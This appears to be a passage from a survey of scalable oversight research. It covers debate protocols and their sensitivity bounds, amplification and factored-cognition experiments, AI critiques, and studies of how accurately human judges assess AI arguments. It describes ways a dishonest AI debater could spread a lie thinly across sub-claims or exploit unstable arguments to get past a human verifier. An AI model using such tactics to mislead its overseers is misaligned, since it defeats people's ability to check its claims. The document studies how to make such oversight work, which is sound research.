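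If people always give the same answer to the same question, the verifier needs at most one human judgment, however long the argument is. If their answers vary, it has to poll people. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning but leaves one out. She predicts that three quarters of people would say the omitted study has a clear methodological flaw. Bob objects, so the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

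The size of the poll depends on a number $K$, which measures how much small shifts in human answers can change the result. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by less than $K$ points. The theorem requires a number of human judgments proportional to $K^2$, so that number doesn't depend on the length of the argument as long as $K$ doesn't.

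That number can still be very large. With $K = 1$, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million answers to one question. The proof's constants are probably loose, and a version the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones. But the verifier also has to notice when Alice's prediction is off by one part in 600, and any poll that precise needs several hundred thousand answers. In the worst case, $K$ grows in proportion to the number of steps. For an argument of 10,000 steps, $K$ has to be far below 100, or the poll takes more human judgments than checking every step once.

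The more basic condition is that Alice can write everything out. This seems realistic for a legal contract, since an AI could go through several thousand pages and justify each passage. But a model may have learned a shortcut that has no short explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) raises the possibility that an explanation people could check would be as long as all the text a language model was trained on.

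The same post tries to make shorter debates work by letting Bob test Alice on problems whose answers he already knows. In the RSA example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she wrongly says it doesn't, he can produce the factor and show that she claims to know things she doesn't. This works only if Bob can make up test problems that look just like the real ones. He can't do this for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, and the post leaves open when the method would work.

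### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Bob gives a probability that Alice's answer is right.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
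4. If these imply a different probability for the main claim than he gave before, Alice gains points if she named the right direction and loses points if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues there.
6. At the last level a person judges the leaf claim, and the score depends on how far off Bob was.

In the logical example, Bob can say that each of Alice's first two statements has a 50% chance of being true and that exactly one of them is false. Alice knows no more than he does, so she can't tell whether his probabilities are too high or too low. When they reach a leaf claim, he gives it a probability of 1,023/1,024. If she always calls that too low, she usually gains about a thousandth of a point, but one time in 1,024 she loses almost a whole point, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets points at the start based on how likely Bob thinks her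 answer is to be true, but this adds little because he knows the answer is false.

Alice does better when she is right and Bob is lying. If he gives a true claim a low probability, he has to keep giving low probabilities to sub-claims further down until he contradicts himself or a person contradicts him. Alice can follow the sub-claim on which he is furthest from the truth. The stakes rise every round, so she wins more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

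But Bob could spread his lie thinly. Suppose a conclusion needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false, without saying which. He then rejects the conclusion outright while giving each sub-claim a probability of about 99%, so he is only slightly wrong about any of them. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's decomposition to be stable. If each sub-answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

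$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable decomposition. When all 99 sub-claims have to hold, $\rho$ is 99.

An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it leads the protocol to reject some true claims rather than approve false ones. They also consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that is highly sensitive to many imprecise human judgments.

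The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. The proof shows that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob, not much larger than she is, who does well against her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. The procedure that constructs Bob needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first end-to-end attempt to train language models in this game and how incentives go wrong in it even when the rewards are carefully matched to the theory.

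The bound on Bob's effort also grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims. It is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Checking sub-claims at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If a few errors among the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion, Bob can show this, and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues there, until a person judges a leaf claim.

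In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If most papers do not support it, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a lie by checking one of these at random, which means her argument has a sensitivity of 4.

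If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the majority. The majority depends on all 50 papers, so Bob's chance of picking the paper with the error may be as low as 1/50, and the sensitivity is 50.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. $\rho$ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. In the case of 50 papers, each one can overturn the conclusion by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If Alice claims 66 papers out of 99, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is enough, and the total is about 3.9.

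Bob picks sub-claims with probability proportional to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting the sub-claims she lied about would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$. Bob therefore has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a lie, even though he doesn't know which sub-claims are false. This $\rho$ is the same number as in the definition of stability.

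After $d$ levels, the chance that Bob is still following a lie is at least $1/\rho^d$. The table shows this for five levels, with 99 sub-claims at each.

| What Alice claims at each level | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers support it | 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million |
| All 99 steps are correct | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

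The full tree has $99^5$ leaves, or about 9.5 billion, so when every step has to be correct, the protocol is no better than checking leaves at random. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers agree, each run has a one in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 runs give a 99% chance. With ten levels instead of five, the chance per run falls to about one in a million. Even if Alice says that all 99 papers agree, the sensitivity is still about 2, because it takes 50 errors out of 99 to overturn a majority.

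Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works on every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together, not judge whether a sub-claim is true. Alice has to know the answer to every sub-claim in her tree, and she needs at least one decomposition with low sensitivity.

### Who pays for the repetitions

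Each run that reaches the bottom ends with one question to the human oracle, so 4,700 runs would take 4,700 human judgments if people answered them all. That is far fewer than 9.5 billion, but a lot for one question about one paper.

However, the repetitions don't have to involve people. When Bob queries the oracle, he is only predicting what a person would say, so he can do the sampling himself. He has copies of Alice break down one path after another until he finds a leaf claim he expects a person to reject, and he takes only that claim to the judge. Li and colleagues similarly describe the protocol as allowing Bob to find a flawed sub-claim for the human judge, and they count the $\rho^d$ repetitions as computation.

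If Bob can predict the leaf judgments well, the repetitions use only the debaters' computation, and one human judgment is enough to settle the debate. If he can't, people have to answer the questions themselves, possibly thousands of them. He would probably predict judgments well about whether a library version matches its documentation, and less well about whether a study's flaw is serious.

Even an unstable argument needs only one human judgment if the debaters write out the entire tree of sub-claims and use doubly-efficient debate. With five levels and 99 sub-claims under each claim, they would have to write out 9.5 billion leaves. Li and colleagues consider writing out trees of this kind infeasible in most cases.

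### Why better rules won't be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better with the same kind of access to human judgment. They suppose that the judge has the help of an honest Bob and that both can see the whole tree. If every breakdown in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the two of them together must ask the oracle at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

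questions to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For a sensitivity of 4, five levels and 90% reliability, that is 820 questions. The reason is that, whichever leaves they tend to look at, there is always some set of leaves that they rarely look at and that would overturn the conclusion. As before, Bob's questions are predictions, so this is a limit on the total work and doesn't say how much of it people have to do.

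The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. Real people are more predictable. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could fully "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption would help. Without one, changing the rules of the debate can't make a sensitive argument work, so Alice has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

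The condition also matters outside debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes Bob. In one of its protocols, a single AI lists every question it would put to people, with their answers, and commits to the list cryptographically so that it can't change the list later. It proves that these answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier then picks entries at random and asks people whether the answers are right. If the conclusion holds up even when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the number of checks needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, about 460 checks would catch a false conclusion with 99% probability.

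If every answer matters, the verifier has to check them all, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can avoid this in general. They suggest making a computation more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help against systematic errors. Their protocols, unlike Li and colleagues', also need someone to specify the whole computation in advance.

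### Which questions have stable decompositions

The answer to whether a drug works may not depend on any single piece of evidence. If two thirds of the studies show that it works, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless and most of the rest would still show that it works. The same may be true of historical and legal questions when several kinds of evidence support the same answer.

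A mathematical proof with 10,000 steps and one false step proves nothing, so its sensitivity is 10,000. Dividing it into chapters and sections doesn't help. If the proof is split into ten parts at each of four levels, the sensitivity is 10 per level, which still multiplies to 10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state every mathematical sub-claim as a proof that a program like Lean can check, and to debate only the less precise claims.

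Many practical questions resemble the proof, even though no program can check them. A contract is safe only if no clause contains a costly mistake, and a program is secure only if an attacker can't find any way in. The stability of an argument about software also depends on what it claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine Alice defending her code with many tests, so that the code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each test. Her argument could be stable if she claims that the program usually does its job, but not if she claims that it has no security holes.

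Sensitivity also depends on the margin. In the budget report, the projected surplus was $90 million, and one grant was enough to wipe it out. If 30 entries are each large enough to do that, the conclusion has a sensitivity of 30. If the surplus were $900 million and no entry could be off by more than $160 million, at least six entries would have to be wrong to wipe it out, and the sensitivity would be at most 5.

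Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about anything that rests on a lot of noisy evidence, such as empirical science. No one has measured how common stable arguments are. The honest debaters in the physics experiments produced long chains of reasoning in which most links mattered, but they weren't trying to minimize sensitivity. Some might have found several separate reasons for the same answer if the rules had rewarded it. Debaters can still use doubly-efficient debate when there is only one line of reasoning and every informal step has to hold, if the argument is short enough to write out.

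## Who breaks the question down, and whether that takes judgment

In the social science example, everyone agreed that a majority of published papers would settle whether the assumption was justified. After that, Alice only had to list the papers and Bob only had to sample them. But proposing that rule already took an important judgment. If journals in the field rarely publish negative results, the majority may well be wrong, in which case even a flawless debate will end with the wrong answer.

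To break a question down, somebody has to propose sub-questions and somebody has to confirm that their answers would settle the original question. An AI can propose the sub-questions, as it does in debate. Confirming that they are the right ones is harder to hand over to an AI, because a debater gains from any breakdown that favors its own side, whether or not the breakdown is valid.

### What a certifier has to see

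Li and colleagues define a valid breakdown precisely. Let $L(x)$ be the right answer to a question $x$. The aggregation rule $M$ takes the question, the sub-questions $y_1, \ldots, y_q$ and an answer $z_i$ to each of them. It can reject the breakdown, but if it accepts, then

$$M(x, y, z) = L(x) \quad \text{whenever } z_i = L(y_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

So if all the sub-answers are right, the combined answer has to be right too. The certifier doesn't need to know any of the sub-answers, so someone who hasn't read a 300-page report might still be able to do the job.

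Some breakdowns are valid but hard to verify. The rule may reject one of these, and the debater who proposed it then loses immediately. Li and colleagues think the rule is still useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid breakdowns.

The sub-questions must also get easier until a person can answer each one directly, because a breakdown that only repeats the question is still valid.

Suppose Alice wants to show that the city can pay its pensions for ten years. She offers three sub-claims: her figure for total income is right, her figure for total costs is right, and income exceeds costs. All three could be true and the city could still run out of money in year four, if most of the income arrives in year eight. A treasurer would probably notice this right away. Other people might not, but they would probably understand it once Bob pointed it out.

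The physics debaters at OpenAI could similarly dispute whether a set of claims supported an answer, which makes certification one more claim to debate. But if the debaters break that claim down too, somebody has to certify the new breakdown. At some point a person has to accept, without further argument, that one claim follows from another.

Amplification has no Bob, so if the person forgets about timing, nobody has a reason to remind them.

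### Experiments that supplied the breakdown

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles in 2018. In one, the model was given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 64 repetitions. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. A program written for the task split each question into easier ones. Splitting such questions can be simple. For example, shuffling 64 times is the same as shuffling 32 times and then 32 more.

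The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved problems. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more examples, but still far fewer for learning to split a task than for learning to do it.

These puzzles have breakdowns that are provably valid, so neither finding nor certifying them tested anyone's judgment.

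OpenAI then tried a less tidy task, summarizing books that averaged more than 100,000 words, most of them novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to do this, but the models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at once. So a program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarized every chunk, then summarized batches of those summaries until one summary remained. People wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They could do this without reading the book, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

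For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the ones people wrote, and they also scored lower than the summaries at any of the intermediate steps.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. But the human checks during training were also limited, because people compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which was either a chunk of the book or a batch of earlier summaries. Nobody judged whether good summaries of the parts would combine into a good summary of the book.

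Some passages can't be summarized correctly on their own. In one from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a love or resentment that builds up through small details across a whole novel. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even if every summary is good. Changing where the program split the text also changed the final summaries significantly, even when nothing else was random.

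Even with a perfect breakdown, the model still has to get each step right. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, where the brackets show how to split the problem. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, these figures fell to 17% and 2%. Working in steps helped at every depth, but GPT-3 still got most of the deeper problems wrong.

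### People who had to find the breakdown

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied whether people could break questions down themselves, and called reasoning split up in this way factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. In its thought experiment, you can also hand up to 100 tasks during that time to much faster copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own time. That is 25 hours of help. If every copy has 100 copies too, the total is more than 2,500 hours, which is longer than most people work in a year. But nobody involved thinks about anything for more than 15 minutes, and most of them don't know the original question.

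In the fall of 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried a version of this on Project Euler, a collection of math problems that require some programming. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, each player had ten minutes to work on a problem before passing the notes and code to someone new to the problem. The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

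These results are less bad than they sound, partly because the teams had little time. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and 48 hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each. Fifteen of the problems had at most five players, so they got 50 minutes or less. On another problem, the answer was off by 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans note that they didn't rigorously compare the teams with people working alone, and that experienced teams might do better. Goldhaber concluded that the experiment showed little about factored cognition in general, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could be at fault.

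One player in the relays sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. None of them found it, because looking for it required understanding both the problem and the program in ten minutes.

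In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, software for trees of questions in which each person saw only their own question. By 2022 Ought was releasing a programming library and a tutorial for combining many calls to a language model, so models had taken over the small steps. The debate protocols of 2025 and 2026 also have an AI propose the breakdown, but they still need people who can recognize a valid one. Neither the relay nor the book summaries tested that skill separately.

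Much of the evidence from ordinary workplaces is also discouraging. Companies have good reason to split thinking work into small independent jobs, but they still hold a lot of meetings, which suggests that the work is hard to split. Suppose a city council member knows that the city plans to close two fire stations, and an actuary knows that early retirement drives pension costs. Either fact might be useless alone, but together they could change the forecast. The council member doesn't know to mention the fire stations, though, and the actuary doesn't know to ask. Someone who understood both subjects would see the connection immediately.

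One reply is that offices suffer from rivalry and high wages, while a tree of copies has a single set of goals and almost unlimited labor. That should remove a lot of waste. But the council member and the actuary aren't rivals, and more staff wouldn't help unless somebody thought to ask about fire stations. A tree can use its extra labor to look for such connections, but 1,000 facts already form 499,500 pairs to check and about 166 million groups of three.

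### Whether a few ordinary skills are enough

Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) calls it controversial whether a tree of people with limited time could do every task we care about. Shah writes that many people suspect thinking requires large contexts and flashes of intuition that such a tree couldn't reproduce.

Paul Christiano hopes that a property he calls universality will answer this worry. An overseer *epistemically dominates* an AI system if, once we know what the overseer concludes, learning what the system believes would give us no reason to change our minds. A scheme such as HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is *ascription universal* if it can dominate any system in this sense. ("Ascription" refers to the fact that a trained network is only a lot of numbers, so somebody has to ascribe beliefs to it. The condition has to hold for every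 reasonable way of doing so.)

The idea is similar to how a very simple computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Beyond that low threshold, a better computer is faster but can't compute anything new. Perhaps reasoning has a threshold too. Enough copies of a person who can follow an argument, notice that they are stuck and ask a useful question might reach any conclusion that a smarter system could justify. People would then need only a few ordinary skills to fill the tree, and it would matter less who they are, although Hubinger expects that to matter a lot.

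A machine's ability to run any program doesn't show that a tree of people can achieve universality, which requires them to reach an answer for reasons they accept. A clerk can work through a program by hand without understanding what it does. In the same way, the people could carry out every calculation inside an AI system and report its answer without having any idea whether to believe it.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

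*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post, raises the hardest case for this idea. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them through insights he couldn't explain. In one story, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$, where the house numbers to the left of house $x$ have the same sum as those to its right. The task was to find $n$ and $x$, given that $n$ is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem.

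This particular puzzle does break down into steps. Setting the two sums equal gives

$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

With $m = 2n+1$ and $y = 2x$, this becomes $m^2 - 2y^2 = 1$. Its solutions give fractions $m/y$ from the continued fraction for $\sqrt{2}$, starting with $3/2,\ 17/12,\ 99/70$ and $577/408$. The fraction $577/408$ gives $n = 288$ and $x = 204$. Anyone can check this with a calculator, since $204^2$ and $288 \times 289 / 2$ are both 41,616.

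So checking the answer takes almost no skill, and following the derivation takes a little algebra. Finding the derivation is much harder, because somebody has to think of replacing $n$ and $x$ with $m$ and $y$, and no obvious sub-question leads there. According to the post, explicit steps are good enough for checking Ramanujan's results but probably couldn't reproduce the intuitions behind them. Mathematicians have now proved nearly all of those results, though even the checking was sometimes slow. As late as 2012, researchers were finding deep results in brief remarks he had made almost a century earlier.

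If an AI theorem-prover worked as Ramanujan did, it could be confident that a formula is true without having a proof. An overseer that can only check proofs would then know less than the AI, so the overseer wouldn't dominate it.

A commenter on the post suggests that HCH could plausibly work out why the theorem-prover's methods succeed and then use them itself, but doubts that this would be quick. Understanding an opaque algorithm might require new theories, and the effort could grow faster than any fixed power of the algorithm's size. Another commenter proposes a weaker standard, under which the overseer treats any computation it can't understand within a set budget as suspect. That may be safe, but it would mean rejecting the work of someone like Ramanujan until someone could explain his methods.

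A tree could also be used to search through many partial solutions, with the model trained to judge better each time which ones look promising, much as programs for chess and Go learn to judge positions. The model can develop an intuition this way without anyone having to describe it. Christiano and colleagues stress that the trained model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the breakdown used in training, and may learn to treat it as a whole. But the model still learns from answers that the tree produced and people accepted. It can become much faster than the tree, but this kind of training doesn't push it toward conclusions that would be rejected in the tree.

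The objection is weaker against debate, because debaters don't learn by imitating people. An AI with Ramanujan's intuition could use it to choose a line of argument and then show the judge only the steps. Two lines of algebra would be enough for the street puzzle, but the AI would have nothing to show for a result that has no short proof yet.

### Critiques instead of breakdowns

An AI can make the judge's task smaller without splitting the question, by pointing out one flaw in the answer. The judge then only has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether it matters.

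In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique short summaries. In one example, a king whom nobody ever sees gives orders, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the story is set in a video game. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the setting is easy to miss but takes only seconds to confirm.

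In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some of them also saw eight critiques that the model had written. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws overall. For the misleading summaries, the person who had hidden the flaw checked the results:

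| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last row shows that people mostly didn't accept the model's suggestions uncritically. But even with its help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Training also gave the model no incentive to mislead them, since it learned by imitating critiques that people had written.

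A critique also gives the judge less to check than a breakdown does. To approve the budget report from a list of sub-answers, the judge has to be sure the list leaves out nothing important, but to reject it because a grant ends after year six, the judge only has to see that this one problem is big enough. If the critic finds nothing, the judge again has to consider what might be missing. Whether the report is sound or the critic missed something depends on how good the critic is.

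Critiques can also point out qualities that get lost when someone cuts a text into pieces. If a summary leaves out a resentment that builds over 400 pages, a critic that has processed the whole novel can identify the omission and quote five passages that show it. GPT-3 couldn't have done this in 2021 because it could only process a few pages at a time. Current models can process a whole novel at once.

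When the judge can't tell whether a critique is right, a second AI can critique the critique, and the judge considers only the newest objection. Suppose a critic says that the grant ends after year six, and the reply is that an appendix extends it to year ten. The judge now has to read one line of the appendix. Li and colleagues note that developers have already used this approach in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, with one model critiquing a proof and another critiquing the critique. The approach assumes that each round leaves an easier question. That is likely when the dispute is about what a document says, but less so when it is about whether the city can prudently count on a renewal, because each reply may raise a new consideration that the judge has to weigh against all the earlier ones.

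Saunders and colleagues also found something close to the Ramanujan problem in their own models. They trained the same model to classify summaries as flawed or not and to describe the flaws. Comparing the two abilities suggested that the model could sometimes detect that a summary was bad without being able to explain why. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them showed no clear sign of closing. A judge who accepted the model's verdict without an explanation would be trusting the model rather than checking it.

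## How accurately people judge the claims put to them

Suppose a debate about the budget report goes as intended, and the judge only has to decide whether the grant on page 287 ends after year six. The judge can still get this wrong in two ways. Another page may extend the grant, so even a correct reading of page 287 gives the wrong answer. Or page 287 may settle the question, but the judge may misread it.

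### Two error rates

Zhang and colleagues give each kind of failure its own probability. They write $q$ for the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and $c$ for the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The person's own error rate is then at most $1-c$. If we assume the worst and count every botched check as a pass, a false claim gets through with probability at most

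$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

With $q$ at 10% and $c$ at 95%, that is 14.5%. A better choice of what to check lowers $q$, while more time, clearer wording or a better tool raises $c$.

The running example is an AI that draws up a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. If there are 100 requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a single conflict passes 99% of the time. If the organizer does each check correctly 90% of the time, more than 300 checks in a row have to pass before the chance of accepting a bad schedule falls to 5%. The organizer would make about 30 mistakes along the way, any of which could lead to rejecting a good schedule.

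In a debate, Bob chooses what to check. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, Bob points to those two entries, and anyone who compares them correctly will see the conflict. A good opponent can therefore bring $q$ close to zero with a single check. But the result then depends entirely on $c$, because no other check can make up for a mistake.

Smaller checks don't always make people's judgments more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking whether an AI has multiplied two matrices correctly. A person who redoes the whole multiplication will catch any error unless they slip, which happens 6.2% of the time in this example. They can instead run five quick random tests, each of which is much easier but misses a wrong answer up to half the time. This lowers the chance of accepting a wrong answer to 3.3%, but also slightly lowers the chance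 of accepting a right one, from 93.8% to 91.1%. The figures for human error are assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would catch errors about as well as the five tests and accept right answers more often.

Zhang and colleagues say that people's reliability at such checks is untested, and that an average success rate wouldn't establish $c$ anyway. The bound has to hold for every claim the AI could lead the person to, including accurate claims that it presents confusingly.

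### Judging a whole debate

In most experiments with people, the judge reads an entire debate and picks one of two answers. A judge who picks the correct answer may have checked the decisive point, but may also have guessed or liked one side's style.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, covers five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions came from ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Participants first gave their general view, for example on whether humans have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong views. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, one was that the United States banned supersonic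 passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable.

After that, some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, whether that statement was right or wrong. Everyone then chose again.

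| | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, right general view | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, wrong general view | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The results are harder to compare because the two groups started ten points apart, and a group that starts below 50% would improve even if everyone simply guessed again. Changes of mind are better evidence. Of the people who were wrong before the debate, 35% changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who were right. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so people who were right were about as likely to switch as people who were wrong. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose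 from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate.

Debate helped, but 39 of the 92 people still chose the false statement, and those who started with the wrong general view were right only 44% of the time. Theorems about debate would be of little use if people judged leaf claims that unreliably.

These conditions differ from those of an ideal leaf judgment in ways that could make the figures too low or too high. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so when the debaters disagreed about a fact, participants could only choose which debater to believe. Most people could settle the question about supersonic flights in a few minutes with a search engine. On the other hand, the researchers assigned the false statements, so the dishonest debater couldn't choose the lie easiest to defend, and nobody had trained it to win. The questions also required knowledge more than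 long chains of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of them answered correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

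### People with strong views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims on two subjects people care deeply about, COVID-19 and climate change, and recruited both people with mainstream views and skeptics. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, which uses a single adviser, by 4% to 10%. On the COVID-19 claims, the advantage was up to 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for skeptics. The mainstream group seems to have gained more partly because consultancy served them worse. They were less accurate than the skeptics in consultancy, although the difference could be due to chance, and about as accurate in debate.

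In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who started with the wrong view gained the most. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Carro and colleagues compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, while Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. A debate can correct many mistaken people without helping them much more than a single adviser would. Even so, the judges in the 2025 study got only 70.1% of the claims right, on subjects that had been in the news for years.

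### Confidence and votes

One way to get more accurate verdicts from unreliable judges is to count only those they feel sure about. Carro and colleagues tried this with people who had judged debates alone or in discussion groups, and whose verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%. Just 27.6% of verdicts met that higher threshold, so almost three quarters were discarded and a quarter of the rest were still wrong. Someone would also have to decide what to do with the discarded cases.

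Voting did somewhat better than individual judgment. The researchers afterwards sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When more confident judges got more weight, the vote was right in 33 groups before and 47 (65.3%) after. The groups improved by 19 points under either method, while the same people improved by 13 points as individuals. Both voting results are statistically significant, but weighting gained only two groups over a simple majority, so it's hard to say whether it's better.

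Voting improves accuracy only slowly when individual judges are just slightly better than chance. If each is right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 61% of the time, and it takes more than 100 judges to reach 95%. But people who share a belief don't make independent mistakes. In the groups where most members started with the wrong general view, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

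Discussing the debate didn't make people more accurate. After reading it, participants talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Of the 127 participants, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 after it.

### Checking an AI's answer with outside sources

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people judge claims better when they can look things up. Each of 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of six things to look into, which GPT-4 wrote to help them evaluate that particular answer.

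Participants with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them.

Participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, since they moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But on average their research made them more confident in the wrong answers too. Many who found nothing that contradicted the AI took this as support for its answer. One participant, who found a legal question too difficult, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

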